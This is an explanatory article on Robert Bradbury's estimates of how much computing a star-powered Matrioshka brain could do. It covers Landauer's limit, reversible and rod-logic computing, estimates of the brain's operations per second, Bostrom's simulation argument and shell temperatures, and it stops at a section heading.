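# Robert Bradbury's estimates of the physical limits of computation and superintelligent thought

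## Who Robert Bradbury was and what he set out to measure

Robert J. Bradbury (1956–2011) was an American computer scientist and futurist who tried to estimate how much thinking a civilisation could do with the whole energy output of a star. In the late 1990s he sketched a machine made of shells of computers nested around a star, with each shell running on the waste heat of the one inside it. He called it a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls, and estimated its speed at about 10^42 operations per second. Dividing that figure by an estimate of the speed of one human brain gives a rough count of how many human minds' worth of thought a star could support.

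Bradbury had some training in microbiology and worked mainly on ageing research for much of the 1990s. In *CORRECTIONS*, a mailing-list post disputing a news story about the Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, Bradbury (2001) wrote that he had the most contact with Ellison between 1982 and 1987, founded a company called Aeiveos in 1992, and researched the biology of ageing through a partnership that Ellison supported indirectly. The other partner stopped investing in late 1997, around when Bradbury began writing about giant computers.

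He also read everything he could find on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Bradbury died of a stroke at 54, and in the obituary *Remembering Robert Bradbury* (2011) the futurist George Dvorsky called him a giant in that field. Dvorsky listed Anders Sandberg, Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Ray Kurzweil among the people he influenced. Dvorsky was a collaborator, which is a reason to discount the praise somewhat, though he also wrote that Bradbury's technology ventures often did poorly. With the astronomer Milan Ćirković, Bradbury published a journal paper, *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), which places advanced digital civilisations in the outer Galaxy, where the surroundings are colder and computing takes less energy. Another paper, with Ćirković and Dvorsky, came out after his death. Centauri Dreams' *Eternal Monuments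 Among the Stars* (2012) describes it as an attempt to widen SETI beyond radio and optical searches by drawing on astrobiology and artificial intelligence.

### The text and its standing

In *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains* (2004), Bradbury traced the idea of the "Jupiter brain", a more or less solid computer the size of a planet, to the private mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, and most probably to a member named Perry Metzger. Bradbury took up the subject around November 1997. Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, was exploring the physical limits of computation in the same years.

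On 6 July 1999, Bradbury (1999) told the Extropians list in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* that Jupiter brains were obsolete and that he had named a better architecture, the Matrioshka brain. He thought an idea needed a good name to catch on, and he took "black holes" as his model. He claimed that a Matrioshka brain would have between 10^15 and 10^16 times the thought capacity of the entire human population. The web manuscript, "Matrioshka Brains", is dated 21 July 1999, and he last changed it in August 2004.

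The paper never went through peer review, and Bradbury warned his readers of that. When a list member praised it that December, he replied in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999) that it was "more a collection of notes" than an organised presentation. In the same reply, he attributed the minimum energy cost of computing to the physicists Hans Bremermann and Jacob Bekenstein. Seven hours later, in *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999), he withdrew this and correctly credited Rolf Landauer. In a 2001 post, *Re: nanobes*, he remarked dryly that the organisers of an optical SETI conference had let him speak, so he did not consider such forums a strong test of anyone's reputation.

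Bradbury's notes were not peer reviewed, so his numbers are only as reliable as his inputs and arithmetic, both of which readers can check. The astronomer Jason Wright still calls the notes "an influential discussion" in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), where he cites an archived web copy. His own analysis, however, finds little to no advantage in nesting the shells.

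### The machine

Bradbury started from a proposal that the physicist Freeman Dyson published in 1960. Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with enough material to catch most of the light, and that astronomers could look for the material's infrared glow. As Bradbury pointed out, Dyson meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, though people usually picture a solid sphere. The "shells" of a Matrioshka brain are swarms of this kind.

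Every object in the swarm needs a collector to take in power, a computer to use it, and a radiator to get rid of the heat. Objects in the innermost shell run on starlight and radiate heat only away from the star. The next shell collects that heat, computes with it, and radiates again at a lower temperature. This continues until the last shell is nearly as cold as the space around it. Bradbury credited part of this idea to microbiology, where he had encountered organisms that live off what others produce.

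The shells would need different materials because they differ in temperature. Bradbury listed candidates from titanium carbide and diamond to silicon and high-temperature superconductors, with the superconductors in the cold outer shells. Each shell would orbit as close to the star as its materials could withstand, to reduce signal delays. He suspected that the computers would make up very little of the mass and that radiators and cooling fluid would make up nearly all the rest, but he admitted that this part still needed working out.

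Bradbury's estimates are scaled to about 10^26 watts of power and about 10^26 kilograms of usable material. The power figure is the Sun's output, 3.8 x 10^26 watts, rounded down to a power of ten. The material is some 17 times the mass of the Earth. The planets together have more than twenty times as much mass as this, but most of it is hydrogen and helium. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly one Earth mass, so Bradbury's material would make a shell about 17 centimetres thick. By comparison, humanity has so far put very roughly a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels into orbit.

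### Limits first

Bradbury asked what physical law permits, looked for a published engineering design that came near the limit, and multiplied to get his estimates. Discussions of advanced civilisations tend to get stuck on motives, such as what a superintelligence would want and why it would build anything. He shared his opinions on these questions freely on the list, but he kept them out of the calculation.

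Bradbury's rule for the first step was "No Magic Physics", which excluded faster-than-light signals and forces unknown to today's science. He preferred to speculate "on dry land rather than in the swamp". In *Re: Setting Space Boundaries* (2001) he quoted with approval the writer Damien Broderick, who had called him "remarkably conservative in his projections". Broderick allowed that the restriction might prove to be a mistake, but thought a scientist was almost obliged to accept it, because without it anything becomes possible and no proposal can be tested.

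For the second step, Bradbury relied on Eric Drexler, the engineer whose book *Nanosystems* (1992) contains detailed designs for machines with molecule-sized parts. Nobody had built these machines, but the designs obey known physics, and Bradbury required nothing more. Dyson had worked in much the same way, and Wright quotes him describing "crude and clumsy methods" that merely prove a thing possible, so finding a more elegant method would not change the conclusion. Bradbury's figure of 10^42 comes from a particular design. If that design works, a better machine may still exceed the figure, as it could not if the figure were a limit set by physical law.

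Bradbury also predicted that long-lived civilisations will converge on the limits set by physical law and spend most of their history there. In *Re: Planetary SETI* (1999), he compared technology with eyes and wings, which evolved many times because they confer such advantages, and argued that physical law is the ultimate constraint. The prediction is much less certain than his arithmetic, since a civilisation might stop early or care about something other than computing. A reader can reject it and still accept his estimate of the machine's capacity, which does not depend on anyone deciding to build it.

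### Operations, watts and heat

An operation is one elementary step of a computation, but what counts as a step varies. It can be a single processor instruction, such as adding two numbers, which involves flipping a great many tiny switches. It can also be the erasure of one bit (a single 0 or 1), which is a far smaller event. Physicists sometimes count changes of a system from one quantum state to another. A speed in operations per second therefore means little unless the kind of operation is specified.

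Energy and power also need keeping apart. Energy, in joules, is the amount a task uses. Power, in watts, is the rate of use, and one watt is one joule per second. Dividing a computer's power by the energy it spends on each operation gives its speed:

operations per second = power / energy per operation

A 100-watt processor that uses 10^-10 joules per operation performs 10^12 operations per second. To think more, a civilisation with a fixed supply of power must use less energy per operation.

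Nearly all the energy a computer uses becomes heat. If the heat escapes more slowly than the power arrives, the temperature rises until the parts fail. On Earth, a fan or flowing water can carry the heat away, but in space it has to leave as radiation. A cold surface radiates far less per square metre than a hot one, so a cool computer in space needs large radiators.

### The price of forgetting

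At IBM, Landauer found that the unavoidable energy loss in computing comes from discarding information, a result he published in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961). In the 1950s, the natural guess had been that every logical step must use about kT of energy, where T is the absolute temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 x 10^-23 joules per kelvin. This is roughly the energy of random thermal motion, and a signal seemed to need at least that much to stand out from the noise. In *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), Landauer described this guess as one of many quick answers in the field that turned out to be wrong.

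His example is a particle that sits in one of two hollows separated by a hump. The left hollow stands for 0 and the right for 1. Suppose the computer has to set the bit to 1 whatever it was before. Someone who knew where the particle was could do this with no net use of energy, either by leaving it alone or by pushing it over the hump and recovering the energy on the way down. But a computer applies the same push whatever the data, and no single push can work without friction. If one could, then running the motion backwards would take a particle at rest in the right hollow to two different places, and the laws of mechanics allow only one. So the device needs friction to bring the particle to the same final state from either hollow, and friction produces heat.

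The amount follows from entropy, which measures how many arrangements a system might be in. Before the reset the bit has two possible states, and afterwards it has one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2 (ln 2 is about 0.69). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T that means heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, it is about 2.9 x 10^-21 joules. Halving the temperature halves the limit, which is why designers of very large computers are interested in running them cold.

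Writers often state the limit more loosely. Wright's earlier *Dyson Spheres* (2020) gives it as the minimum heat for a single logical operation such as AND. That is fair for ordinary circuits, where an AND gate discards its inputs. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, so a 0 doesn't reveal which pair produced it. A NOT gate only swaps 0 and 1, so it loses no information and has no such minimum.

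Reversible computing extends that exemption to whole programs by never erasing a bit. Landauer's 1961 paper describes a suitable three-bit device, which leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only when both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and the inputs are still there. Landauer doubted that anyone could build a useful computer this way, because its memory would fill with leftover bits, and erasing them would release the heat the design had saved.

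Landauer's IBM colleague Charles Bennett showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) how a machine can clear its leftover data reversibly. Because the input determines the leftovers, the machine can run forwards while keeping a record of its steps, copy the answer onto blank memory, and then run backwards until the record is gone. Bennett stated the general result in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), writing that any deterministic computation can be reprogrammed in reversible steps, provided it keeps a copy of its input. Landauer came to agree, and wrote in *Information is Physical* (1991) that a computer need not use any minimum amount of energy per step.

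Some critics have objected that any actual device will dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy on every step, reversible or not. Bennett concedes that almost all real computers dissipate vastly more. But he replies that physicists have worked out explicit models in which the energy dissipated per step shrinks towards zero as the machine slows down, and that cells copy DNA into RNA by reactions that are reversible in practice. Bradbury counted this slowness among the drawbacks of reversible computing, along with the extra circuitry for saving information, which makes chips bigger and delays signals. For his estimate he chose Drexler's computer, which is reversible in this sense and does its logic with sliding rods of molecular size. Bradbury described the energy it uses as "the very low price of 'friction'".

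## From a star's power to operations per second and human brains

Bradbury's unit of account was Drexler's rod-logic computer. On the Extropians list, Bradbury described it as one cubic centimetre in size and drawing 10^5 watts, roughly the average consumption of eighty American homes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, gives its speed as 10^21 instructions per second and its size as that of a sugar cube, leaving out the cooling and the power supply. Dividing speed by power gives its efficiency:

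10^21 instructions per second / 10^5 watts = 10^16 instructions per second per watt

Drexler's *Nanosystems* lists the same efficiency. Each instruction costs 10^-16 joules. The Sun's 3.8 x 10^26 watts could run 3.8 x 10^21 of these computers, and together they would perform

3.8 x 10^21 computers x 10^21 instructions per second = 3.8 x 10^42 instructions per second

Rounding the Sun's power down to 10^26 watts, as Bradbury did, gives exactly 10^42 operations per second. This derivation is a reconstruction from his inputs, but a table in his manuscript has the same ratio. Its last entry is a galactic community that has 10^36 watts and performs 10^52 operations per second, or 10^16 per watt. The "operations" in Bradbury's headline figure are therefore processor instructions, not bit erasures.

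Packed together, the computers themselves would occupy 3.8 x 10^21 cubic centimetres, the volume of a cube about 156 kilometres on a side. At the density of diamond, they would weigh about 1.3 x 10^19 kilograms, roughly a ten-millionth of the material Bradbury allowed. That fits his suspicion that nearly all the mass would go into radiators and cooling fluid.

The number of instructions per second is proportional to the power the swarm uses. In his July 1999 post, Bradbury guessed that a single shell of computers might use about 30% of a star's output and a nested set 80 to 90%. For the Sun, these shares would give 1.1 x 10^42 and about 3.2 x 10^42 instructions per second, so nesting would roughly triple the total. The efficiency of the computers matters far more, because Drexler's design is thousands of times more efficient than anything in production.

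### The speed of a brain

To turn instructions into brains, Bradbury needed a speed for the brain, and he got one by multiplying three numbers:

6 x 10^10 neurons x 50 firings per second x 1,000 operations per firing = 3 x 10^15 operations per second

The text of his manuscript gives the product as 300 trillion (3 x 10^14), a tenth of the correct value, so using that figure makes the number of brains ten times too high.

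In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith did a similar multiplication using more recent neuroscience. He consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI systems might match human abilities. He multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, by 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each synapse and 1 to 100 operations per signal, to get 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. These are floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals.

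Bradbury's firing rate is at least fifty times Carlsmith's. But a typical neuron has thousands of synapses, so Carlsmith's inputs imply about a thousand to a million operations each time a neuron fires, while Bradbury used a thousand. These differences partly cancel, and Bradbury's 3 x 10^15 operations per second is well within Carlsmith's range.

In *Brain limits* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, whom Bradbury cited, used the brain's energy supply to estimate a limit on its processing rate. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and the signal jumps from gap to gap. Merkle estimated that each jump uses 5 x 10^-15 joules, so a supply of 10 watts can power at most 2 x 10^15 jumps per second. He then converted jumps into synapse operations by considering how people recognise an image, which takes about a tenth of a second. In that time a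 signal can cross at most 100 synapses and probably travels about 100 millimetres. That is one synapse per millimetre, or about one per jump, so the limit is about 2 x 10^15 synapse operations per second. Merkle thought this figure was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Its closeness to Bradbury's corrected product is reassuring because the two methods have little in common.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from what a computer would need to do the same work, rather than from its neurons. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he started with the retina, which researchers understand unusually well. It detects edges and movement in about a million patches of the image, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching a retina would take about 10^9 instructions per second. The brain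 is very roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec's earlier *After Life* (1989) had put the figure for the whole brain at 10^13, a tenth of that.

When a list member complained in April 2000 that Moravec had ignored the chemistry inside neurons, Bradbury defended Moravec. He replied that Moravec's figure was for the instructions an ordinary computer needs to do what parts of the brain do, however the brain does it. Someone who doesn't know what a network of neurons is doing has to simulate the network, including its neurotransmitters and hormones, and the computing power needed for that is a separate matter.

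The computation needed can also be far larger. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports three estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom for copying a brain in software: 10^18 operations per second to model neurons and their spikes, 10^22 to model their electrical behaviour in detail, and 10^25 to model the cells' chemistry. The survey also includes a 2018 estimate from Drexler, who compared AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 10^15. So the builders of a Matrioshka brain would get far more minds out of it if they understood how minds work than if they had to copy neurons.

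In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10%. One reason is the Landauer limit, by which a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 x 10^21 bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations per second than that.

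### How many brains a star could run

Using Bradbury's corrected estimate of the brain's capacity, 10^42 operations per second is equivalent to about 3.3 x 10^26 human brains. About six billion people were alive in 1999, so the machine would have about 5.6 x 10^16 times the capacity of humanity. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's capacity.

| Operations per second for one brain | Where the estimate comes from | Brains in 10^42 | Times a humanity of six billion |
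|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec, from the retina | 10^28 | 1.7 x 10^18 |
| 3 x 10^14 | Bradbury's manuscript as printed | 3.3 x 10^27 | 5.6 x 10^17 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^27 | 1.7 x 10^17 |
| 3 x 10^15 | Bradbury's inputs, correctly multiplied | 3.3 x 10^26 | 5.6 x 10^16 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom, top of a synapse count | 10^25 | 1.7 x 10^15 |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, neurons and spikes | 10^24 | 1.7 x 10^14 |
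| 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^20 | 1.7 x 10^10 |
| 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^17 | 1.7 x 10^7 |

The result varies by eleven orders of magnitude depending on the brain estimate used. Even with the least favourable estimate, one star would have 17 million times the computing capacity of all humanity.

Bradbury's estimates are inconsistent. His July 1999 post claimed 10^15 to 10^16 times humanity's capacity, which is 6 to 60 times below the figure that follows from his inputs. For 10^42 operations per second to give the July range, a brain would have to perform about 2 x 10^16 to 2 x 10^17 operations per second. His manuscript equates one nanocomputer with 10^6 to 10^7 brains, which implies around 10^18 times humanity's capacity for the 3.8 x 10^21 nanocomputers the Sun could run. In December 2002, he told the list that one nanocomputer had the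 capacity of only 10^5 to 10^6 brains.

The manuscript's range for the nanocomputer matches the misprinted brain estimate, since 10^21 divided by 3 x 10^14 is about 3 million. The 2002 range matches the corrected estimate, which gives about 330,000. Bradbury did not explain the change in his post. Calculating directly from the inputs gives a single figure of a few times 10^26 brains.

### The same machine in silicon

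Bradbury also gave a lower estimate for readers who doubted Drexler's machines. He estimated that, even with ordinary silicon chips, humanity could have a computer with over a million times humanity's thought capacity by 2250. He wanted the project to be possible with technology that existed or soon would. In *M-Brain memories*, an August 1999 post, he wrote that people could start building a Matrioshka brain right away and replace its Pentium chips with nanocomputers as it developed.

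A million humanities, at 3 x 10^15 operations per second per brain, would perform about 2 x 10^31 operations per second. Real silicon powered by a whole star could do much better. Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017), in *Matrioshka Brain*, calculated that a machine running on the Sun's output could reach 9 x 10^18 times the peak speed of China's Sunway TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer at the time. The TaihuLight peaked at 1.25 x 10^17 floating-point operations per second, so the machine would reach about 10^36, or some 60 billion humanities on Bradbury's brain estimate.

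Chips have improved since. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second on 700 watts. The Sun could power enough of them for about 5 x 10^38 operations per second, a few thousand times less than Bradbury's 10^42. A low-precision operation takes less work than a general instruction, so the gap is probably somewhat larger. Still, the doubtful part of the project is building the swarm. A civilisation that managed it would have an enormous amount of computing power even if rod logic never worked.

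### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom used the figure of 10^42 in an argument that at least one of three things is true: humanity will almost certainly die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage of very advanced technology, almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. If a fair share of civilisations reach that stage, and even a few of them run enormous numbers of these simulations, then simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else. Bostrom therefore had to show that a civilisation could have enough computing power to run that many.

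He estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take 10^32 to 10^35 operations, by multiplying 100 billion people, 50 years each, the seconds in a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. He argued that simulating their surroundings would add little, because the computer could leave out microscopic detail until someone was about to observe it. A machine running at the speed Bradbury estimated would complete the simulation in less than 10^-7 seconds.

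The draft puts 3 million seconds in a year instead of about 31.5 million, and its stated product is more than ten times too low even for the numbers as printed. With both errors corrected, the total is about 1.6 x 10^34 to 1.6 x 10^37 operations, which would take the machine up to 16 microseconds. The errors are too small to undermine the argument, as Bostrom expected when he wrote that errors of several orders of magnitude would not matter much.

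Bostrom's argument still holds under much less favourable assumptions. If simulating a brain takes 10^25 operations per second, simulating the full history takes about 27 minutes. With 10^17 per brain and a silicon machine that performs 10^36 operations per second, it takes about 15 seconds. With the higher brain estimate and the slower machine, it takes about fifty years, so a civilisation could still run some twenty million histories in a billion years. Bradbury's figure is therefore far larger than Bostrom needed. Bostrom preferred it to the much higher physical bound that the physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated because he wanted a cautious lower bound on future computing.

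Bostrom described the machine as a single computer with the mass of a large planet, built on known designs. The mass is right, since 10^26 kilograms is about the mass of Neptune, but the description is misleading because it omits that the 10^42 figure depends on a star's whole output. Bradbury had pointed out in July 1999 that an object the size of Jupiter would melt if it used that much power. An Earth-sized computer in the Earth's orbit, running on the sunlight that falls on it, would have about 1.7 x 10^17 watts and could perform some 2 x 10^33 instructions per second with Drexler's technology. It would need up to two and a half hours for each history, so the argument would still hold.

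Besides enough hardware, the argument requires that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Bostrom assumed this, and also that copying the brain in enough detail, for instance neuron by neuron, would be sufficient. He considered this widely accepted, though not beyond dispute.

### Operations and thought

An operation count measures hardware, and a fast computer without a suitable program does not think. Bradbury knew this, and in his April 2000 post he called instructions per second a questionable measure for brains and suggested "neural operations per second" instead. Each neural operation would combine the multiplying and adding in a neuron with some allowance for the chemicals that change its state. He thought the computers of the time were very bad at this kind of work, and that chips combining processor and memory would be several orders of magnitude faster at it.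 The number of brains a machine can match therefore depends on its design as well as its instruction rate.

In the manuscript he remarked that a brain cannot use all its capacity on one problem. A person doing long division cannot use the parts of the brain that handle vision and balance, whereas a general-purpose computer can use every processor if the problem splits into parts. On such a problem, a computer with one brain's worth of operations could do far better than a person, so stating its capacity as a number of brains would understate its ability.

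Accounting for communication may instead lower Bradbury's count of brains. He wrote in December 1999 that the brain's architecture suggests communication may matter more than computation. Supercomputer engineers use a similar measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is the number of links a computer can follow each second through a large network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats each signal crossing a synapse as one such step and gets 0.18 to 6.4 x 10^14 TEPS for a brain. If brains had the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as the few computers that AI Impacts compared, a brain would be equivalent to about 10^16 to 3 x 10^17 floating-point operations per second. By this measure, Bradbury's count is 3 to 100 times too high. AI Impacts has not checked how similar the ratios are, so the adjustment is only a rough guide.

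Memory is another constraint. When Bradbury claimed in 2002 that a nanocomputer could match up to a million brains, another list member, Eugen Leitl, replied that this was true of operations but not of stored bits. Leitl was confident that one person would fit in a glass of water but unsure about a sugar cube. The arithmetic partly supports him. A cubic centimetre of diamond contains about 1.8 x 10^23 atoms. Shared among 330,000 brains with 10^15 synapses each, that is about 500 atoms per synapse, and those atoms would have to handle both computing and memory. The swarm as a whole has more room, because 10^26 kilograms is about 300 grams per brain. Radiators would take up most of that mass, though, and Bradbury expected Matrioshka brains to need more storage as they aged and accumulated memories.

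The total of 3 x 10^26 brains could mean that many separate minds or a single vast one. Separate minds would be much easier to run, and Bostrom's argument requires only those. Each could run inside one nanocomputer or a small group of them, with signals travelling a few centimetres at most. A mind that filled the whole swarm would have to send signals across distances like that from the Sun to the Earth, which light takes over eight minutes to cross. Bradbury conceded that making such a mind larger brings diminishing returns.

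## Heat, erased bits and signal delay

Bradbury's 10^42 operations per second depends on Drexler's design, but the Landauer limit applies to any computer that erases bits. The Sun's output is about 4 x 10^26 watts, and erasing one bit at 300 kelvins takes at least 2.9 x 10^-21 joules. A swarm at that temperature could therefore erase about

4 x 10^26 watts / 2.9 x 10^-21 joules per bit = 1.4 x 10^47 bits per second

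This assumes the swarm can turn all the sunlight into useful work. Wright makes two corrections. Sunlight carries some entropy, so a shell at 300 kelvins can use at most 95% of the energy as work. But radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than ordinary heat at the same temperature. Together, these corrections raise the limit slightly, to about 1.8 x 10^47.

The ceiling is about 10^5 times Bradbury's figure, which seems to leave a lot of room for better machines. Part of the gap exists because he rounded down the Sun's power. At equal power the ratio is about 35,000, because Drexler's computer uses 10^-16 joules per instruction.

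The remaining gap is misleading too, because one instruction takes many logic steps. Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) gives the specifications of Drexler's basic processor: a million gates and 100,000 logic rods in a cube 400 nanometres wide, running at about a billion cycles per second on 60 billionths of a watt. At one instruction per cycle, each instruction uses 6 x 10^-17 joules. If every rod moves once, that is 6 x 10^-22 joules per rod, a fifth of the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A perfect conventional processor that erased one bit per rod would therefore use about five times as much energy as Drexler's. A swarm of these conventional processors, operating at 300 kelvins and powered by the Sun's whole output, would carry out about 1.4 x 10^42 instructions per second, barely more than Bradbury's figure.

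### Friction instead of erasure

In rod logic, a knob on one rod either blocks another rod or lets it slide, and the second rod's position records the result. When the machine has finished with that result, it draws the rods back in reverse order. Each rod retracts while the rods that determined its position are still in place, so no information is lost, and most of the energy stored in the springs returns to a flywheel.

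The remaining energy loss comes from friction. The MIT computer scientists Michael Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, cite Drexler's estimate of 2 x 10^-21 joules per rod operation at 10 billion operations per second. They treat the loss per operation as proportional to speed, so it would be a tenth as large at 1 billion operations per second. An ordinary logic gate of 1997 lost 1.5 x 10^-14 joules each time it switched, about 250 times what Drexler's processor uses for a whole instruction.

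Bradbury told the Extropians list in *Singularity heat waste* (2006) that one can compute "effectively for *free*", but friction limits his machine to 10^42.

The nanocomputer also has to get rid of its heat. Reaching 10^21 instructions per second would take a trillion of these processors, which would draw about 60,000 watts and fill only about a fifteenth of its cubic centimetre. Packed solid, they would produce about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, a power density that Drexler wrote was beyond any possible means of cooling.

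Drexler's computer therefore needs coolant channels, and Bradbury calculated that the coolant would have to flow at close to the speed of sound. Pumping it harder makes the flow turbulent, which takes much more power. Thicker channel walls withstand more pressure but conduct heat more slowly and put the processors further apart. He believed that pumping would use tens of per cent of the 100,000 watts, which is roughly the share the processors don't use.

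Avoiding erasure also takes time and memory. Bennett's original method of running a computation backwards doubles the running time, Quanta Magazine (2025) reports, and needs enough memory to hold the whole record of the computation. In 1989 he published a method that needs less memory, but Frank and Knight calculated that the version using the least memory would take about a year to do a one-minute job on a processor of their day.

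Programs designed to be reversible from the start can avoid most of this. Frank and Knight's group wrote one that simulates an electron's wave and can run indefinitely without accumulating leftover data. Physics simulations suit this method because the laws of physics are reversible. A mind that keeps observing an unpredictable world is a harder case because new observations fill its memory until it must erase something.

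### Could a better design add ten orders of magnitude?

Bradbury's manuscript suggests that designs beyond rod logic might raise capacity by a factor of 10^10 to 10^20. Elsewhere it gives a factor of only 10^2 to 10^4 for thinking "smaller", which is much easier to defend.

Running the same computers more slowly can increase their total capacity. If the energy lost to friction per operation is proportional to speed, a computer running at a tenth of the speed uses a hundredth of the power. The star can then power a hundred times as many computers, which together do ten times as much computation. Total capacity grows as the square root of the number of computers until the material runs out. Bradbury allowed 10^26 kilograms, nearly eight million times the mass of the nanocomputers in the basic design. Turning all of it into computers would multiply capacity by about 2,800, but the need for radiators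 makes the real gain smaller.

Merkle and Drexler's helical logic, which uses electric fields to move single electrons through a circuit at about 1 kelvin, could also help. Frank and Knight give its loss as 10^-27 joules per operation at 10 billion operations per second, two million times less than rod logic at the same speed. Much of this advantage comes from the low temperature, but space is at 2.7 kelvins, so the machine would need a refrigerator, which uses power and adds heat. The fairer comparison is the entropy each device produces, which is about 7,000 times lower for helical logic.

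Bradbury conceded in December 1999 that helical logic "really doesn't fit into an M-Brain anywhere". His reasons were the power needed to keep it so cold and the size of the radiators, which would lengthen signal delays.

A gain of 10^10 would reduce the energy used per instruction to 10^-26 joules. At 300 kelvins, even with no friction, that is enough to erase only one bit every 290,000 instructions, or about one bit every 30 billion rod movements. A gain of 10^20 would allow one erasure every 3 x 10^15 instructions. Any machine makes occasional errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, so the machine's parts would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel include the erasures needed for error correction in their account of a civilisation's energy budget in *Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’* (2019), and Wright makes the same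 point about reversible computers around stars.

No law of physics rules this out, since reversible computing has no minimum energy use per step. But the published designs support a gain of thousands, which would put a Matrioshka brain at perhaps 10^45 or 10^46 instructions per second. The higher range is a guess that assumes inventions nobody has described.

### Reversible hardware since 1999

When Bradbury wrote, groups at MIT and the University of California, San Diego were working on reversible chips made from ordinary transistors. These chips charge and discharge their circuits gradually, using an oscillating power supply that recovers most of the energy. Frank and Knight estimated that the best version then possible would produce almost a hundred million times as much entropy per operation as rod logic at the same speed. They calculated that a stack of about 200 reversible layers would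 nevertheless do more operations per square centimetre than any conventional machine made by the same process, because it would produce much less heat.

Progress since then has been slow. Quanta Magazine points out that the way designers connect transistors also wastes energy, so engineers have to design the whole chip for low heat loss. By early 2025, detailed simulations of reversible test circuits had shown that they could cut energy use by a factor of about 4,000, although the savings in a real chip depend on how well its power supply recycles energy. Nvidia's H100 chips, powered by the whole Sun, would fall short of Bradbury's figure of 10^42 by a factor of a few thousand. If whole processors achieved the simulated savings, silicon would come close to that figure without rod logic.

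Molecular mechanical logic also exists only in simulation, and nobody has built a rod-logic computer. Researchers have modelled a molecular gate and combined copies of it into reversible circuits, including one that adds two bits.

### How far apart the shells would be

A shell must radiate as much power as it receives. The power it radiates per square metre is σT^4, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 x 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A shell that radiates the star's whole output L outwards at temperature T therefore has the radius

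R = sqrt(L / (4 pi σ T^4))

Halving the temperature makes the shell four times as wide and gives it sixteen times the area. The table applies the formula to a shell around the Sun at five temperatures. Distances are in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The last column gives how thick the shell would be if it contained all of Bradbury's 10^26 kilograms.

| Temperature | Radius | Time for light to cross the shell | Thickness using all the material |
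|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.16 AU | 3 minutes | 7 metres |
| 300 K | 1.8 AU | 30 minutes | 5 centimetres |
| 100 K | 16 AU | 4 hours | 0.7 millimetres |
| 30 K | 176 AU | 2 days | 5 micrometres |
| 10 K | 1,600 AU | 18 days | 70 nanometres |

These crossing times support the delays in Bradbury's manuscript, which range from "minutes" to "hours-days", but not the final stage he described, a machine at 5 AU and below 30 kelvins. A shell of that size and temperature can radiate less than a thousandth of the Sun's output.

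Dimming the Sun could make this stage workable. Bradbury expected the builders to eventually take the Sun apart and remove its heavier elements, which would slow its fusion and let the computers move inwards. The smallest red dwarf stars shine at about a thousandth of the Sun's brightness or less. But a machine with a thousandth of the power would run about a thousandth as many rod-logic computers at the same speed, giving about 10^39 instructions per second.

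The formula also shows why a machine with more capacity thinks more slowly as a whole. If bit erasure is the limit, the total rate of computing is roughly proportional to 1/T, because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. Doubling the rate means halving the temperature, which makes the machine four times as wide, so signals take four times as long to cross it. Its parts therefore work for longer before receiving signals from one another, and the machine does eight times as much computing during each crossing.

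A processor running a billion instructions per second on a 300-kelvin shell would carry out nearly two trillion instructions in the time one signal took to cross the shell. In the brain, a signal can cross 100 synapses while a person recognises an image. If a joint thought likewise took 100 successive crossings of the shell, it would last two days, or almost seven months on a 30-kelvin shell.

Bradbury wanted most messages to go inwards, where the paths are shorter. Frank and Knight recommend a mesh, in which each processor communicates directly only with its neighbours. Both arrangements work well for problems that split into mostly separate parts, but help little with a thought that needs the whole machine at each step.

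### Erasing the bits somewhere else

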